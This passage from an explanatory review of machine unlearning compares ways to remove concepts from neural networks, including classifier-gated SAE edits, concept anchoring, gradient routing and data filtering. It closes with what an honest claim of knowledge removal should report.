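The tradeoff between removal and damage depends on the method, and some methods do better on both. Another image method, UCE, beat MACE on both counts, scoring 73.8 on long descriptions and keeping 86.0% of similar objects, but it scored only 82.6 when the prompt used the object's name. In Gemma, PISCES left the model with the same accuracy on the erased concept as ELM did, but caused far less damage.

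Developers can also limit damage by applying an edit only when it seems relevant. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) attributes the side effects of earlier feature edits to imprecise interventions. Its method uses a classifier to check each input and edits the activations only if the input appears to concern the unwanted topic. This leaves the knowledge in the weights. The second goal then depends on the classifier recognising every way of asking about the topic, and anyone who has the weights can switch the edit off.

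When a developer removes a fact from a model, losing some other knowledge may be unavoidable. To stop a model from inferring that a writer was born in Kuwait, the developer must delete either the fact that she was born in Kuwait City or the fact that Kuwait City is in Kuwait. Many unrelated answers depend on the second fact.

### Giving a concept a known place

Instead of searching a finished model for a concept, developers could decide during training where the model will represent it. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tried this with small networks that compress a colour into a vector of four or five numbers and then rebuild it. They wanted red to lie along the first axis, v = (1, 0, 0, 0). For examples labelled red, training added the penalty

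1 − z·v

where z is the colour's vector, scaled to length 1. The penalty is 0 when z points along the axis and 2 when it points the opposite way. Another penalty kept the vectors from bunching together. Only about 83 of 96,064 training samples carried the label, yet this was enough to organise the other reds around the axis.

Subtracting the component along the axis then removed red without affecting colours such as lime, cyan and purple. The average squared error for red rose from 0.00 to 0.28. Outputting mid-grey instead of red, with all three colour values at 0.5, would give an error of (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²)/3 = 0.25, so the network had lost most of the colour.

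Making the change permanent was harder. When Fraser and Wielopolski set the weights that write and read the first axis to zero, the error rose by 0.33 for red and by 0.34 for cyan, because nothing had kept the network from using the same axis for cyan. They then trained new networks with extra penalties that pushed all samples away from the axis early in training, before the networks began using it for red. In these networks, deleting the axis raised the error for red by 0.34 and left cyan intact.

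A developer can delete a direction safely only if they know that the concept lies along it and that nothing else does. The usual methods of finding a direction in a trained language model don't guarantee either.

These networks are tiny, and the detailed results come from models chosen from 60 training runs partly for how selectively they responded to the edit. A colour is also much simpler than a body of facts. In a transformer, attention heads could copy information about a concept from other tokens, and the residual stream could carry it past the layer with the reserved axis. It is not known whether anchoring would work in a transformer.

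Gradient routing has the same aim, and works by controlling which weights learn from which examples. Training adjusts every weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error. When a passage is labeled "lighthouse", a mask sets the gradients to zero outside a chosen part of the network, so only that part learns from the passage. Developers can later delete that part.

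Both methods require a decision before or during training, so they can't help a developer who wants to remove a concept from a finished model. They also depend on labels, so the rest of the network may learn about lighthouses from an unlabelled passage that describes a tower that warns ships. The colour experiment suggests that unlabelled examples can still end up in the reserved place, but all the reds in that experiment were close to the labelled ones, and a description of a concept may be much less similar to its name.

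### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering removes texts containing a fact before training begins. A model that was never trained on the fact can't store it in a second direction, and retraining on text that omits the fact can't bring it back. The retraining test on invented authors supports this approach, because the model trained without those authors resisted relearning better than any unlearned model.

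That comparison is small, and it is unusually favourable to filtering because the invented authors appear in only one dataset. Real knowledge appears in many texts, wordings and languages. A filter that searches for "lighthouse" would keep a page that only mentions "a tower that warns ships". A filter broad enough to catch that page might also discard pages about harbours, optics and coastal history, which would damage related knowledge much as removing extra directions does. The model might also infer a missing fact from the texts that remain.

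Filtering is also expensive to repeat, because the model has to be retrained from scratch each time. Wei and colleagues note that doing this for every newly found problem would cost too much for an image generator, and the same applies to large language models. Filtering also can't stop a model from using a fact that someone puts in the prompt, or from learning it later from a text that states it. At most, we can reasonably expect a removal method to ensure that the model learns the fact no faster than one that never knew it.

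### What an honest claim of removal must report

Developers who claim to have removed knowledge from a model should state which of the three goals the claim concerns and give the unedited model's scores on the same tests. They should report results for questions that differ in wording, form and language, and say whether they used those wordings to build the edit. Someone should also read the answers for meaning, to catch paraphrases.

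A claim that an edit removed knowledge should cover closely related concepts as well as general knowledge. It should also include the layers and components the edit changed and, if the edit used an autoencoder, how much of the activations its features left out.

Comparisons of retraining texts can mislead when the number of training steps differs. An earlier benchmark found that retraining on related text restored knowledge most effectively, but it made one pass through each set of text, so larger sets produced more updates. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for each set and compared the highest score reached at any step, most of related text's advantage disappeared. In one test with Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as text about the character.

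A claim that knowledge has been removed should state the retraining data, the number of steps, and the highest score during retraining, not only the final score. Developers should try retraining on related text, unrelated text, and text in the same format as the test questions. They should also give the same training to a model that never learned the facts, for comparison.

An honest claim about PISCES in Llama 3.1 8B would include the drop in accuracy to 7.7% along with the accuracy after retraining and on similar subjects. It would still need figures for indirect and translated questions, and for a model that had never learned the concepts.
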